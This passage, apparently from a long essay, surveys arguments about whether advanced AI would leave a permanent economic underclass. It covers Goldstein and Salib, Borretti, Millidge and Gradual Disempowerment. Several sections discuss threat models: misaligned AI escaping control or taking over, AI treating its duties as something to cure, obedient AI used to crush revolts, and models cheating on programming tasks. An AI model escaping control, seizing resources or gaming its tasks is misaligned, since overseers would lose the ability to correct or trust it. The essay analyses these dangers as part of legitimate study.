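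These comparisons are more reassuring about human nature than about power, because tall people and mathematicians still need everyone else's work, while an enhanced class that owned the machines might not. So this claim depends more on whether ordinary people keep their leverage than on how large the biological difference is. Bostrom makes an exception for a person or small group enhanced so radically that they could take over the planet. Their creators would have to make sure beforehand that they were humane, much as a programmer should before launching a superintelligence.

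The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the enhanced would not be right to put themselves first, because moral status has a threshold. In his view, anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account is a person, and doing this better does not make someone more of a person. People generally don't think, for example, that a brilliant judge has a stronger right to life than a mediocre one.

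Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there might be another threshold higher up. A language school may put students of quite different ability in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough still moves to the advanced one. Similarly, all human persons could share one moral status while beings far beyond the human range had a higher one. Agar draws on Jeff McMahan, who argues that protection against being sacrificed comes in degrees. Even if it were permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million others, it might still be wrong to kill one of these higher beings to save the same million.

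Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the higher status. Agar answers that this is to be expected, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. He thinks we should defer to the sincere judgement of much cleverer beings, as a weak student of mathematics defers to a strong one about whether 0.999… equals 1. But the strong student gains nothing from the answer, whereas the enhanced beings would be deciding their own privileges, and people can be sincere and still judge in their own favour. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to create them.

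Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks Buchanan's reply to the objection fails but that a different one is available. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) points out that if rights depend on capacities, unenhanced people would keep all their rights because they would keep their capacities. Bostrom likewise denies that giving some people more moral status takes it from others. When Western societies extended full status to women and to men without property, nobody else had to lose it. This is persuasive about rights taken one at a time, but it doesn't fully answer Agar, since a person could keep every present right and still lose whenever one of those rights conflicted with the claim of a being who had higher moral status.

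Winning this argument would not guarantee good treatment. Fukuyama recalls that the American Declaration of Independence proclaimed equality in 1776 but left out women and black people. They could reason and hold others to account, so they were above Buchanan's threshold, but they lacked the power to make others treat them as equals.

### A divide by choice

Falling prices and public provision would not help if people refused the technology. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy where genetic enhancements are safe, effective, affordable and voluntary, and the government may subsidise them. Bognar deliberately leaves out unequal access, because a scenario that included it would already assume much of its conclusion. The society's only flaw is that many people distrust the government, companies and scientists.

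Bognar expects this to be enough. The science is hard to follow, large corporations sell the treatments and the state regulates them, so people who already distrust business and government have reasons to stay away. Many also believe that nature is safe and technology is not, or that changing our genes would make us less human. Similarly, many people refused the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, some because they thought the vaccines would alter their genes. Educated people would on average be more willing to accept enhancement, and politicians could turn refusal into a sign of loyalty. Over time the families who accepted would become healthier, cleverer and richer, and the prospects of those who refused would worsen.

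This is probably the most believable route to two classes described in the genetics debate, since it needs neither a conspiracy nor a price barrier. But Bognar assumes that the enhancements are unquestionably good for people. Real ones would have unknown side effects, and parents who expected a better version in a few years might sensibly wait. The choice might not stay very free either. Fukuyama asks whether anyone could hold back without falling behind once others had enhanced themselves.

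How long such a divide lasted would depend on the technology. Someone who refused a vaccine, a drug or an implant could change their mind later. But if parents refused embryo editing, their child would have to live with that decision, because no later treatment could reach every cell. That child could still choose differently for the next generation, so the divide would persist only if families passed on their distrust or the unenhanced could no longer afford to join.

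## The view that a split would be temporary, or tolerable if everyone is rich

Some people accept that AI could make wealth far more unequal but don't expect this to be a lasting problem. They may think the gap would close again, as large gaps have before, or that it could last without doing much harm because even the poorest people would be rich by today's standards. These claims need separate answers, since how long a gap lasts doesn't settle whether it is harmful.

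### How great fortunes might lose their lead

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, a reply to Rudolf's essay, lists eight reasons to doubt that inequality would stay fixed. One, which he considers "pretty likely", is that governments would tax great wealth. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today may do so because the economy needs capitalists, and he expects them to be less generous to immortal owners who do no work. If taxes keep the largest fortunes growing more slowly than the economy, each fortune's share of the total shrinks.

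The tax wouldn't have to be high. Suppose everyone's investments grow at the same rate, and each year the government takes 2% of every large fortune and shares it out among people who save it. A large fortune's share of all wealth falls to 36% of what it was after 50 years, and to 13% after 100 years, but only if the government keeps collecting the tax throughout. These figures are the same whether investments grow by 5% a year or by 500%, because growth increases the fortune and total wealth by the same proportion.

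Fast growth could also make small savers rich. Alexander imagines that investments multiply a thousandfold in a year and that everyone gets a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all has only the next payment. A billionaire has $1 trillion, which is still 40,000 times as much as the saver. Saving therefore gets people out of poverty but doesn't reduce the ratio between their wealth and a billionaire's.

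Alexander suspects that the largest gap would eventually be between generations. People alive today would have had a thousand years to save, while the young would only just have begun to collect their payments. In that case today's poor would end up in an upper tier, and the young would form a lower one.

Inheritance could also divide fortunes. If each heir has four children and splits the fortune equally among them, each grandchild of the original owner gets a sixteenth. With artificial wombs and robot nannies, a rich person could have thousands of children. Alexander doubts this would matter much, because some owners would keep their fortunes whole.

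The galaxy has about 400 billion stars and there are only about 3,000 billionaires, so the rich would need many more people to settle it. They might compete for settlers by offering good conditions. Or they might leave everyone else on Earth and fill the galaxy with their own descendants, who would be roughly equal to one another and would soon make up nearly all of humanity. The Gini coefficient would then be low, but only because the people left behind would be too small a share of the population to affect it.

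### Why Marx's forecast failed

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue more generally that people who forecast permanent tiers are repeating Karl Marx's mistake. Marx correctly saw that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated wealth and power, but he assumed this would continue until the system broke down. Instead, wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, inequality is lower and more people have political power. Goldstein and Salib credit markets, which created jobs nobody could have foreseen, and voters, who built the welfare state.

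Goldstein and Salib add that the first owners of a resource may not keep their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and a government can break up a company that grows too powerful. They would even let whoever first reaches a planet keep it, within limits on size, because they expect trade to transfer it to whoever can use it best.

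Trade moves a planet to a new user, but the seller is paid for it, so trade does little to equalise wealth. The break-up of Standard Oil didn't make Rockefeller poorer either, because he kept his shares in the successor companies and they soon rose in value. Newcomers who invent something better do displace old fortunes, but once machines do the inventing, the gains go to whoever owns the machines, as Trammell and Patel argue in the case of founders.

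A deeper difficulty with the comparison is that workers won these gains while employers and governments needed them, and full automation would end that need. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that everyone's income would then depend entirely on politics and law.

Goldstein and Salib reply that human work may stay valuable even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing time earns $1,000 in drug research, and an AI system could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in six minutes. Taking those six minutes away from research costs $100, so hiring the bookkeeper is worthwhile at any wage below $100 an hour. On this reasoning, wages rise as machines become more valuable. If an hour of computing time earned $10,000 in research, the bookkeeper could earn up to $1,000 an hour.

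The same arithmetic can also leave the bookkeeper with a very low wage. If computing power becomes so plentiful that the last hour of it earns only $2, the most a firm would pay a person is 20 cents. Goldstein and Salib also accept that wages could collapse if machines and people competed for resources both need, such as land or energy, or if explaining a task to a person cost more than the work was worth. Comparative advantage therefore probably protects workers best while chips are scarce, but Trammell and Patel were writing about a later time, when machines are plentiful.

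### Whether votes would be enough

Voters will have power before automation is complete, whereas most of the workers Marx wrote about could not vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that if AI displaces labour on a large scale, the people who want redistribution will be a majority rather than a small, poor minority. Suppose machines take the jobs of a tenth of all voters every two years. After ten years, half the voters are out of work and want compensation, while the other half still have jobs and could strike. The two halves would be in a strong position if they acted together, but people who still had good salaries might side with the machines' owners until they lost their own jobs.

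Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why the rich ever agreed to share power. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and the rich take 90. The poor could win a revolt only when the government is weak, perhaps one year in ten, and after the destruction they would have 60 a year. In a weak year the rich could offer them 60 not to revolt. But the poor know the rich would withdraw the offer once the government recovered, leaving them with an average of only 15 a year, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can vote themselves 60 every year and have no reason to revolt, and the rich keep 40.

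The vote works as a promise because taking it back requires either broad consent or a coup. But in the model, the rich concede only because they fear revolt. If machines could put down any revolt, the rich would have no reason to extend the vote to people who lack it, and a coup to take it away from those who have it would be less risky. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once the economy and the army no longer need human labour.

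Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that revolts would get harder, because new technology might put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens. Kulveit, responding to Trammell and Patel, objected that such weapons would threaten people more than machines. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own and demand a share from the rulers. That would restrain rulers only if the agents were not fully aligned with them, so better intent alignment would weaken this protection.

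Goldstein and Salib also draw on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' spending by the number of supporters they need. A dictator with $100 billion who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $100 million. A president with the same budget who depends on 50 million voters could give each only $2,000, and would win more support by building roads and schools. Goldstein and Salib see no reason for this to change after automation. But the theory also implies that leaders would rather depend on fewer people, and it explains how leaders behave under elections better than why they would keep holding elections.

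Goldstein and Salib argue that a state living on AI revenue need not neglect its people the way some oil states do, because taxing a resource is different from owning it. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and needs few citizens to sell it, whereas a democracy that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. Ordinary people would be among these owners if they received enough money to buy AI systems. If one company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could have the government take it over and share out the proceeds.

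This answer works well for people who own AI, but those who don't would have only their votes. If the state took over a single company, the distinction would disappear, because the state would then own the resource itself, as the Gulf monarchy does. Goldstein and Salib also cite Norway's oil wealth, but Norway still needed its people's work. The state could take over the company only if the company's machines didn't resist. Alexander suggests that governments check whether AI companies instruct their models to side with the company or the government in a conflict. He thinks a polite request from the White House would be enough to change such an instruction now, and that the change could matter enormously later.

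The past is therefore a fairly good guide only if voters act while employers still need their labor. If they wait, they will depend on institutions that earlier generations won because employers needed their labor.

### Selling shares in the universe

The most concrete arguments that a rich lower tier is acceptable relate to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six forecasters published in July 2026. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters warn that if the race continues and companies succeed in aligning their AI, a tiny group of people could end up controlling the world.

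Life on Earth in this scenario is extremely comfortable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI takes most office jobs and the government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's response to the AI Futures Project's announcement.

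The lasting inequality comes from ownership of resources in space. *AI 2040* covers this in an epilogue and a supplement because, Alexander explains, the forecasters worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Everyone receives a claim on these resources, which they can sell for assets on Earth. A reader on the Alignment Forum puts each claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies if 20 billion are within reach. Critics object that people who were rich before AI could buy up the claims, which would carry the old distribution of wealth over into permanent ownership of space.

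The same reader doubts that many people would sell. Suppose buyers have $100 trillion between them and 8 billion people hold equal claims. To buy every claim, they could pay each seller at most $12,500, which is less than three days' income for someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year. Even if the buyers were 200 times richer, each seller would get at most $2.5 million, or about 19 months of dividends.

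Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests more caution. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few owners soon gained control of much of Russian industry. But many Russians sold because they urgently needed cash, and people with such a large dividend would not. They might still give up a galaxy that nobody can reach for millions of years in exchange for a house by the sea. Rules against selling would prevent this but would also stop people from making trades they wanted.

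Owners would also need their claims protected from other settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought develops the idea and accepts that it would be a form of lock-in, but its version would let legitimate authorities update the rules, for example after a vote.

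Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets relies on governments that can tax fortunes and correct mistakes. A nightwatchman that enforced property claims and ignored later votes would protect the first distribution of property from these corrections. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen doubts that property would survive superintelligence, but if it did, it could be more secure than any property has ever been.

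### More galaxies, more years

Critics of the epilogue argue that it would leave people unequal in lifespan as well as luxuries. A second mansion adds much less to a person's life than the first. But any mind, biological or digital, needs energy to run, and the universe's usable energy is limited. If ageing no longer killed anyone, a person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. Someone who sold their only galaxy would then be giving up most of their future, perhaps before understanding what it was worth.

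This complaint is hard to judge because the amounts involved are so large. A human body runs on about 100 watts. The Sun will give off enough energy over its lifetime to power one body for more than 10^34 years, if anyone could store it, and a galaxy contains billions of stars. The owner of a single galaxy would therefore be poor only in comparison with people who own more. The loss is still enormous if every extra year of life is worth as much as the last, but it may not be a loss at all if a person could have enough life after the first trillion years.

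The critics also compare this future with rich countries today. Wealth has left almost no famine deaths there, but people still die for lack of money because they ration their medicine or have nowhere to live. Something similar might happen after AI, although a dividend of $1.6 million would cover any medicine whose price didn't rise with incomes.

Another worry is that politicians could easily shorten "a permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone in it is rich" to "a permanent underclass is acceptable", and then never pay the dividend. This is speculation, but the phrase "permanent underclass" has already changed its meaning several times, and policymakers did read the same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

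### Grabbing wealth before lock-in

Expecting lock-in can do harm even if lock-in never happens. Suppose the founder of an AI company could spend an extra year testing a product for dangerous behaviour. If she expects to work for another 30 years, the test takes up a thirtieth of her remaining career. If she believes that everyone's position will become permanent in two years, it takes up half the time she has left to get rich. She would then have a strong reason to skip the test and oppose any law that required it.

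Some people already talk as though the deadline were real. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay inspired much of the talk of an underclass, said he was saving to buy galaxies. One investor's remark doesn't show that anyone has cut corners on safety, but the jokes Sun heard in San Francisco about escaping the permanent underclass rest on the same belief, and some of the people telling them build AI.

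The critics acknowledge that the supplement warns of this danger. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, it says, they will spend the transition improving their own positions instead of cooperating to reduce risk. One idea in the epilogue is to reserve a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critics doubt that this would work, because people who fear permanent poverty will save money first, and anyone who wants the reward can fake altruism.

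A credible promise that later generations could redistribute wealth would do more to slow the rush to get rich, because people would gain less from being rich at a particular moment. Secure property rights in galaxies would intensify the rush. This gives us a practical reason to care whether a split is permanent, whether or not inequality is bad in itself.

### What a rich person could object to

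In a richer version of the earlier example, the Riveras get $1.6 million a year and the Halls get $1.6 billion. Both families are healthy and expect to live for centuries. If only absolute welfare counts, this is much better than the world where each family lived on $80,000, and the Riveras have no reason to complain.

People who think the gap is bad in itself have to answer the levelling-down objection. Suppose the Halls lost their fortune and nobody else gained anything. The gap would be smaller, so they would have to say that the world had improved in at least one way, which many people find hard to believe.

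But the Halls' wealth can also make the Riveras worse off in absolute terms. If there are 100 houses on a beach and 100 families like the Halls want them, the Riveras can't afford one on $1.6 million a year, or even on $16 million. Alexander expects people to compete for things like old paintings and land on Earth, but he doesn't think unequal shares of prestige goods sound like a particularly harmful form of inequality. That is reasonable for paintings, but it would be less reasonable for influence over a court or an election, where the Halls' gain could deprive the Riveras of their rights.

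Some people care about relative standing because they don't want others to look down on them. Living apart from richer people might solve this problem. In one of Alexander's scenarios, the rich live together on their own planet, and the average person in the year 10,000 has never met anyone with a different amount of money. Each family could also live in a virtual world where it was the richest. The Riveras would no longer feel inferior, but people who want richer people to respect them as equals may not be satisfied with never meeting them.

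Domination means living under someone who can interfere in your life as they please, and neither distance nor a higher income would remove it. Suppose the Halls own the planet where the Riveras live. The Halls are kind and have never evicted anyone, but the Riveras still have to think about what might offend them, and a payment of $3 million a year wouldn't change that. A right to leave with their property would help the Riveras if another planet would accept them.

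The scenario includes rules against slavery and torture, and a participant in the Alignment Forum discussion suggests adding some right to leave. The planet owners Alexander describes declare themselves immortal god-kings and compete for subjects, but they would have to treat people well only if their subjects could go elsewhere.

The chance to rise is harder to assess. Rudolf thought people should feel some horror at a world where children live "in the shadow of their parents" forever. His concern was that people could no longer change the wider world by their own efforts. Movement between tiers wouldn't be enough to fix this, since a yearly lottery that swapped families at random would provide plenty of it. But if machines were better scientists, artists and entrepreneurs than any human, people would largely lose that influence even if everyone had the same wealth. The Riveras' research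 still wouldn't matter, however much redistribution gave them.

But permanence makes domination worse. A person who lives under a bad government today can hope that it will lose an election or that its leader will die. If the leader is immortal and a machine enforces the rules, neither may ever happen. The case for tolerating a rich lower tier is much stronger if its members own secure property, can leave, and can still vote to change the rules. But people with those powers would still have much of their leverage, so their society would be very unequal but not fully split.

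## The view that AI would displace rich and poor alike, so alignment comes first

A rich lower tier could keep its votes, property and right to leave only if some human authority still protected them. Many people who study AI risk doubt that any would. They expect both the Halls and the Riveras to lose, so they see little point in asking how the two families should divide the galaxies.

In the simplest version of this view, a superintelligence pursues its own goals, nobody can stop it, and it has no more reason to spare the rich than the poor. Scott Alexander takes the possibility of lasting inequality seriously, but in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies* he grants that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". Another reader objects that this depends on the AI's goals, since not every misaligned system would try to seize everything.

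The fact that fair shares matter only if alignment succeeds doesn't quite establish that alignment must come first. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have a 50% chance of keeping control of AI and, if they do, a 50% chance of avoiding a split. The chance of achieving both is 25%, and adding ten percentage points to either figure raises it to 30%. Improving the odds of control does more good only if a split society is still much better than losing control. If a split society is half as good as an undivided one, and losing control has no value, ten extra points on the chance of control add three times as much value as ten extra points on the chance of avoiding a split. So people who find a rich lower tier tolerable have a stronger reason to put alignment first.

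Other writers go further and argue that the rich would lose their place even if AI did exactly as it was told.

### From workers to owners to rulers

In the June 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti addresses people who hope to save themselves by buying shares in AI companies or working for one. The essay assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. Borretti imagines this happening by 2036 but doesn't claim to be able to prove it.

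The resulting society is a pyramid. AI systems and robots form the base and do the work. The state is at the top because its monopoly on force lets it decide who owns what. Between them is a very thin layer of people who own the companies. Everyone else is outside the pyramid. A few might find work as the human face of a machine, or as a doctor who takes the legal blame for an AI's decisions, but these jobs offer no advancement. The economy still has customers because the state taxes the companies and pays out welfare, which people spend on food and rent.

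Borretti agrees with the people Sun interviewed up to this point, but he argues that the owners would no longer be needed. Aristocrats once supplied the army's officers, but here machines would plan and fight the wars. The factories would run without their owners, and the government could give the AI orders directly. Suppose a war breaks out and the government demands an arms company's factories. The owners sue, so the government arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the company's board, and the AI that runs the company goes back to building missiles.

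Seizing property usually hurts a government later, because people stop working and investing if they expect the state to take the results. Borretti argues that an aligned AI would work just as hard for its new owner after a seizure. On this argument, intent alignment removes one of a government's main reasons to leave shareholders' property alone, even though shareholders might expect it to protect them.

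Rulers are the last people AI displaces. They have far less knowledge than the AI systems, and they need to sleep. A state that has to wake its president before it can answer an attack will lose to one that doesn't, so rival states hand over more and more decisions to AI. Eventually the leaders only pick from lists of options, and the AI systems that write the lists can predict what they will pick. Democracies have tended to beat autocracies, but Borretti thinks this tells us little about AI, because both sides were human, and a democracy of apes would still lose to a human dictatorship.

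The first two steps leave people in the upper tier. When the generals take the shares, that tier gets smaller and more powerful, and the Riveras are no better off. Only the third step removes humans from the upper tier, and it depends on rivalry between states. Leaders would not need to move fast if one state had already won, or if the main rivals had agreed not to race, as they do in *AI 2040*.

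Borretti says the second step depends on how much political power the rich have, and he thinks they have little. It also depends on what the makers trained the machines to do. An AI that obeyed its legal owners until a court ruled otherwise would not accept the generals as its new board. Borretti also concedes that comparative advantage might make an economy that includes people stronger than one without them.

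He doesn't conclude that alignment comes first, and his argument is a better case for not building a superintelligence than for aligning one. He doubts that it would serve people forever, because he expects it to see its duties towards them as an affliction to cure, much as someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder sees a compulsion. Even if alignment did work, people would still live under masters they could not resist.

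### Roman senators and English landowners

Some critics of the rush to get rich before AI takes over think Rome shows where it leads. Conquest gave Roman senators many slaves, whose labour let them undercut free small farmers. Many farmers fell into debt, sold their land and rented it back. In the late third century the emperor Diocletian made many occupations hereditary. Under Constantine, the law tied many tenants to the land they worked. Medieval serfdom grew partly out of these arrangements, so the Romans created something like a permanent underclass.

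The senators lost their own position before they could benefit. Citizens had once fought Rome's wars, but the later empire relied on professional soldiers and foreign troops, whose commanders gradually took over the government too. By the eighth century, military rulers and bishops held power across the former western empire, and the senators no longer ruled any of it as a class. Some senatorial families survived by adapting, especially in Gaul. In the AI version of this scenario, owners use AI to suppress everyone else and then lose power to it.

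The critics sort possible futures by whether AI stays under its owners' control and whether power ends up in a few hands:

- If AI escapes control, money no longer matters.
- If AI stays under control and one group wins, that group will probably shut down all rival AI and ruin the people who invested in it. A fortune could even make its owner a target, as it did when the Roman dictator Sulla outlawed his enemies and confiscated their property.
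- If AI stays under control and power remains spread out, rival projects continue, and any of them could still go badly wrong.

This argument is persuasive as a warning that money made now guarantees nothing. But in the third case many owners would still have their companies, and the critics give no strong reason to think the owners would lose them soon.

The Roman comparison is also weaker than it seems. More than 400 years separate Diocletian's accession from the eighth century, and a split that lasts that long is permanent for anyone who lives in it. The serfs stayed at the bottom because their new lords needed somebody to farm the land, so Rome is a precedent for replacing the people at the top, not for ending the tiers. The soldiers who displaced the senators had ambitions of their own, and an AI army would resemble them only if it was misaligned. If it obeyed disloyal human commanders,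 people would still be on top.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, gives a more peaceful example. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, and industry needed a lot of capital. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Factories earned more than farmland, and much of the growth came from new firms that landowners couldn't easily buy into. People who ran businesses also understood them far better than their investors did, and Millidge expects this gap to be even wider between AI managers and human shareholders.

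Even small losses would add up. If newcomers took 1% of the old owners' share of the economy each time new industries replaced old ones, the old owners would have 37% of their original share after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers probably take more than half in each round, which would leave the old owners with less than 7% after four rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. If AI systems could own property, they might be the newcomers, and humanity's share would shrink even while most people got richer.

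One reader replies that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another makes the more important point for alignment that if aristocrats had owned half the capital, and half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept their half. Reliably aligned AI would put today's owners in roughly that position. Millidge's argument is therefore mainly about AI that can act for itself, which is why Millidge wants people to keep a monopoly on long-term planning and build only AI that strictly follows human instructions. This is much closer to "alignment comes first" than Borretti's conclusion is.

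### Whether anyone would honour a share certificate

Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that property rights are entries in government databases, which hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. He doubts that a company head who had aligned a superintelligence to himself would resign because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the stronger army. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign their property away.

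Lermen adds that a truly benevolent AI would not protect the owners' advantage either, because an AI that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Value alignment could then end the split by raising the lower tier, whereas a misaligned AI would end it by displacing the owners.

Alexander replies that Lermen has left out the kind of alignment companies are attempting, in which they write a specification describing how their AI should behave and train the AI to follow it. He expects these specifications to keep requiring AI to serve its users, obey the law and defer to some corporate board, which would later include the government. A chief executive who wanted to add "help me stage a coup" would need the alignment staff to agree, and shareholders and the government would object. Money might then keep its value, partly because the people in charge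 are rich and partly because nobody has time to replace the system.

Critics answer that training on a specification hasn't fully worked, since current models still cheat on programming tasks. They add that Stalin took power largely by appointing loyal people. Alexander points out that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams criticised its chief executive, quit and founded competitors, which suggests the executive would struggle to get such people to betray humanity in secret. Another reader thinks a whole company could more easily align AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense, which would create a split.

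Alexander defends this only as one possible future, and Lermen acknowledges that he considers it unlikely. This future requires alignment to succeed and existing institutions to survive. But several of the alternatives would still have a human upper tier. In the examples of the Spanish taking the gold and the executive refusing to resign, other people become the upper tier.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that even AI systems with goals of their own might leave human property alone if the law let them own property too. By comparison, the other 49 American states could take roughly $1 trillion in wealth from Alaskans, but then people in every other state would fear being next and stop investing. AI systems that robbed humans would have the same reason to fear one another, even if human work had become worthless.

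Assadi accepts that this fails if one AI becomes far stronger than everyone else, if AI systems can coordinate perfectly, or if they settle on a rule that protects only AI. He gives a 5–10% chance to an explosive takeoff driven by AI improving its own software. His most plausible example of total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British colonists suddenly met a people who had lived in isolation for thousands of years. He therefore expects people to be safer if AI develops gradually within human institutions.

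Zvi objects that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will end up with all the capital even if they respect human property rights. He adds that very wealthy groups without power have often lost their property while everyone else kept theirs. This seriously weakens the Alaskan comparison, because Alaskans have votes and seats in Congress, and human owners might have nothing similar in an economy run by AI.

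### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of society even if every AI system followed its instructions. They think economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without people, which limits how badly they can treat people. AI would remove that dependence and make deliberate steering less effective.

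Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and roughly 60% of output goes to pay for labour. A nurse can buy coffee because she earns a wage and because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. If machines did all these jobs, people would have less money to spend, and firms would increasingly produce for other AI-run firms.

Rudolf and Drago argue that states would also need people less. Even a dictator now depends on police officers who could refuse an order, but machines could replace the officers and help the dictator stop protests before they began. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that killed its followers died out with them. If AI systems could produce ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without human believers.

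This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions will lose to a faster one that doesn't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, co-author David Duvenaud says that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would come to look irresponsible, like letting a child operate while visiting a parent's workplace.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society could rescue another. The government could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Duvenaud expects many of them to become full-time activists, because the only way to get a raise would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. He thinks governments would then have a reason to take power away from them.

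People might stay rich but lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities.

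Well-aligned AI advisers could warn people about all this, which Duvenaud considers the biggest reason for hope. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as sometimes happens before a war. Governments might also keep fully obedient AI for themselves and allow citizens only versions that refuse to help them organise against the government. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. That estimate is a personal judgement, and it is less convincing than the mechanism he describes.

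*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That is a fair point about the early stages, because if governments and markets stopped working for people, they might also stop producing enough chips and power stations, unless machines already ran those industries.

People would probably not all lose influence at once, although Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about humanity as a whole. Office workers might lose influence years before generals or large shareholders did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone, so the members of those teams would keep their positions longer. If governments kept obedient AI for themselves, officials and citizens would already be in different tiers.

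*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the score doesn't show how that influence is distributed. A score of 0.1 could mean that everyone has a small say, or that a few thousand people hold all the remaining influence. Anyone who fears a split can therefore accept nearly everything in *Gradual Disempowerment* and add that some people would lose their leverage much earlier than others.

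### How long people would stay on top

The main reply to this view is that humans might stay in control long enough for a split to form. The critics who compare owners to Roman senators think a society of rich owners and a permanent underclass might last only a few years. But the best outcome they expect after that is a police state run by a smaller group of owners, who would still be a human upper tier. Millidge also expects the owners to lose their position, but over decades or even centuries. He thinks human political power would outlast human economic power.

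If machines take most jobs in 2036 and the last human owners lose control in 2066, a Rivera child born in 2030 would live in the lower tier from age six to 36. The Halls joining her there afterwards would not make up for those years. This period could begin even without full automation. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so many people could lose their leverage while others still ran the companies and the government.

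Decisions made in those years could also affect whether people lose control of AI at all. Whoever is in charge decides how quickly to build stronger AI, how carefully to test it and how much authority to give it. If a small group makes these choices under pressure from rivals, nobody without leverage over that group can make it slow down. Voters who lived on AI profits might want to go just as fast, but they could later change their minds and choose to slow down.

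## The view that successful alignment would leave the split in place or widen it

Some writers argue that if people keep control of AI, whoever gives it orders would face fewer limits than any earlier ruler or employer, because human staff can refuse an order and a perfectly obedient machine can't. On this view, intent alignment protects people from the AI itself but leaves them less protected from its operator. Leicht applies similar reasoning to states, claiming that well-aligned AI would strengthen the leading countries.

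### Alignment to a user and alignment to society

In an early comment on an online AI safety forum, one writer distinguishes atomic alignment, which makes one AI system serve one user, from social alignment, which makes all AI systems together serve society as a whole. If AI becomes very capable before anyone achieves atomic alignment, it serves nobody. If people achieve atomic alignment but not social alignment, the writer expects a small minority to gain absolute power and create an extremely unequal future, possibly with wars between factions. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user intended.

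The commenter thinks the remedy depends on how many powerful systems there are. If one system outclasses all the others, whoever controls it has all the power, so it must either be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If everyone has a personal AI, and these together match the AI of companies and governments, aligning each one to its user could be enough, as long as the systems cooperate well. If there are many powerful systems but far fewer than there are people, the commenter expects companies and governments to use their capital to gain power through AI until everyone else is irrelevant, and thinks only regulation that spreads access to AI would prevent this.

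Another participant doubted that technical research could help, because a government with an obedient AI can already use it on behalf of its voters, and a group that has pulled far ahead has no reason to adopt a technique for sharing power. The commenter answered that serving a whole population raises its own design problems. Somebody has to decide how to combine conflicting wishes, and a powerful AI could magnify any flaw in the method. If there are only a few systems, anyone who hijacks the channel the public uses to instruct them gains enormous power. These are real engineering problems, but solving them would help only if the people in charge adopted the solutions, so social alignment is at least as much a political task as a technical one.

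### A danger that does not end

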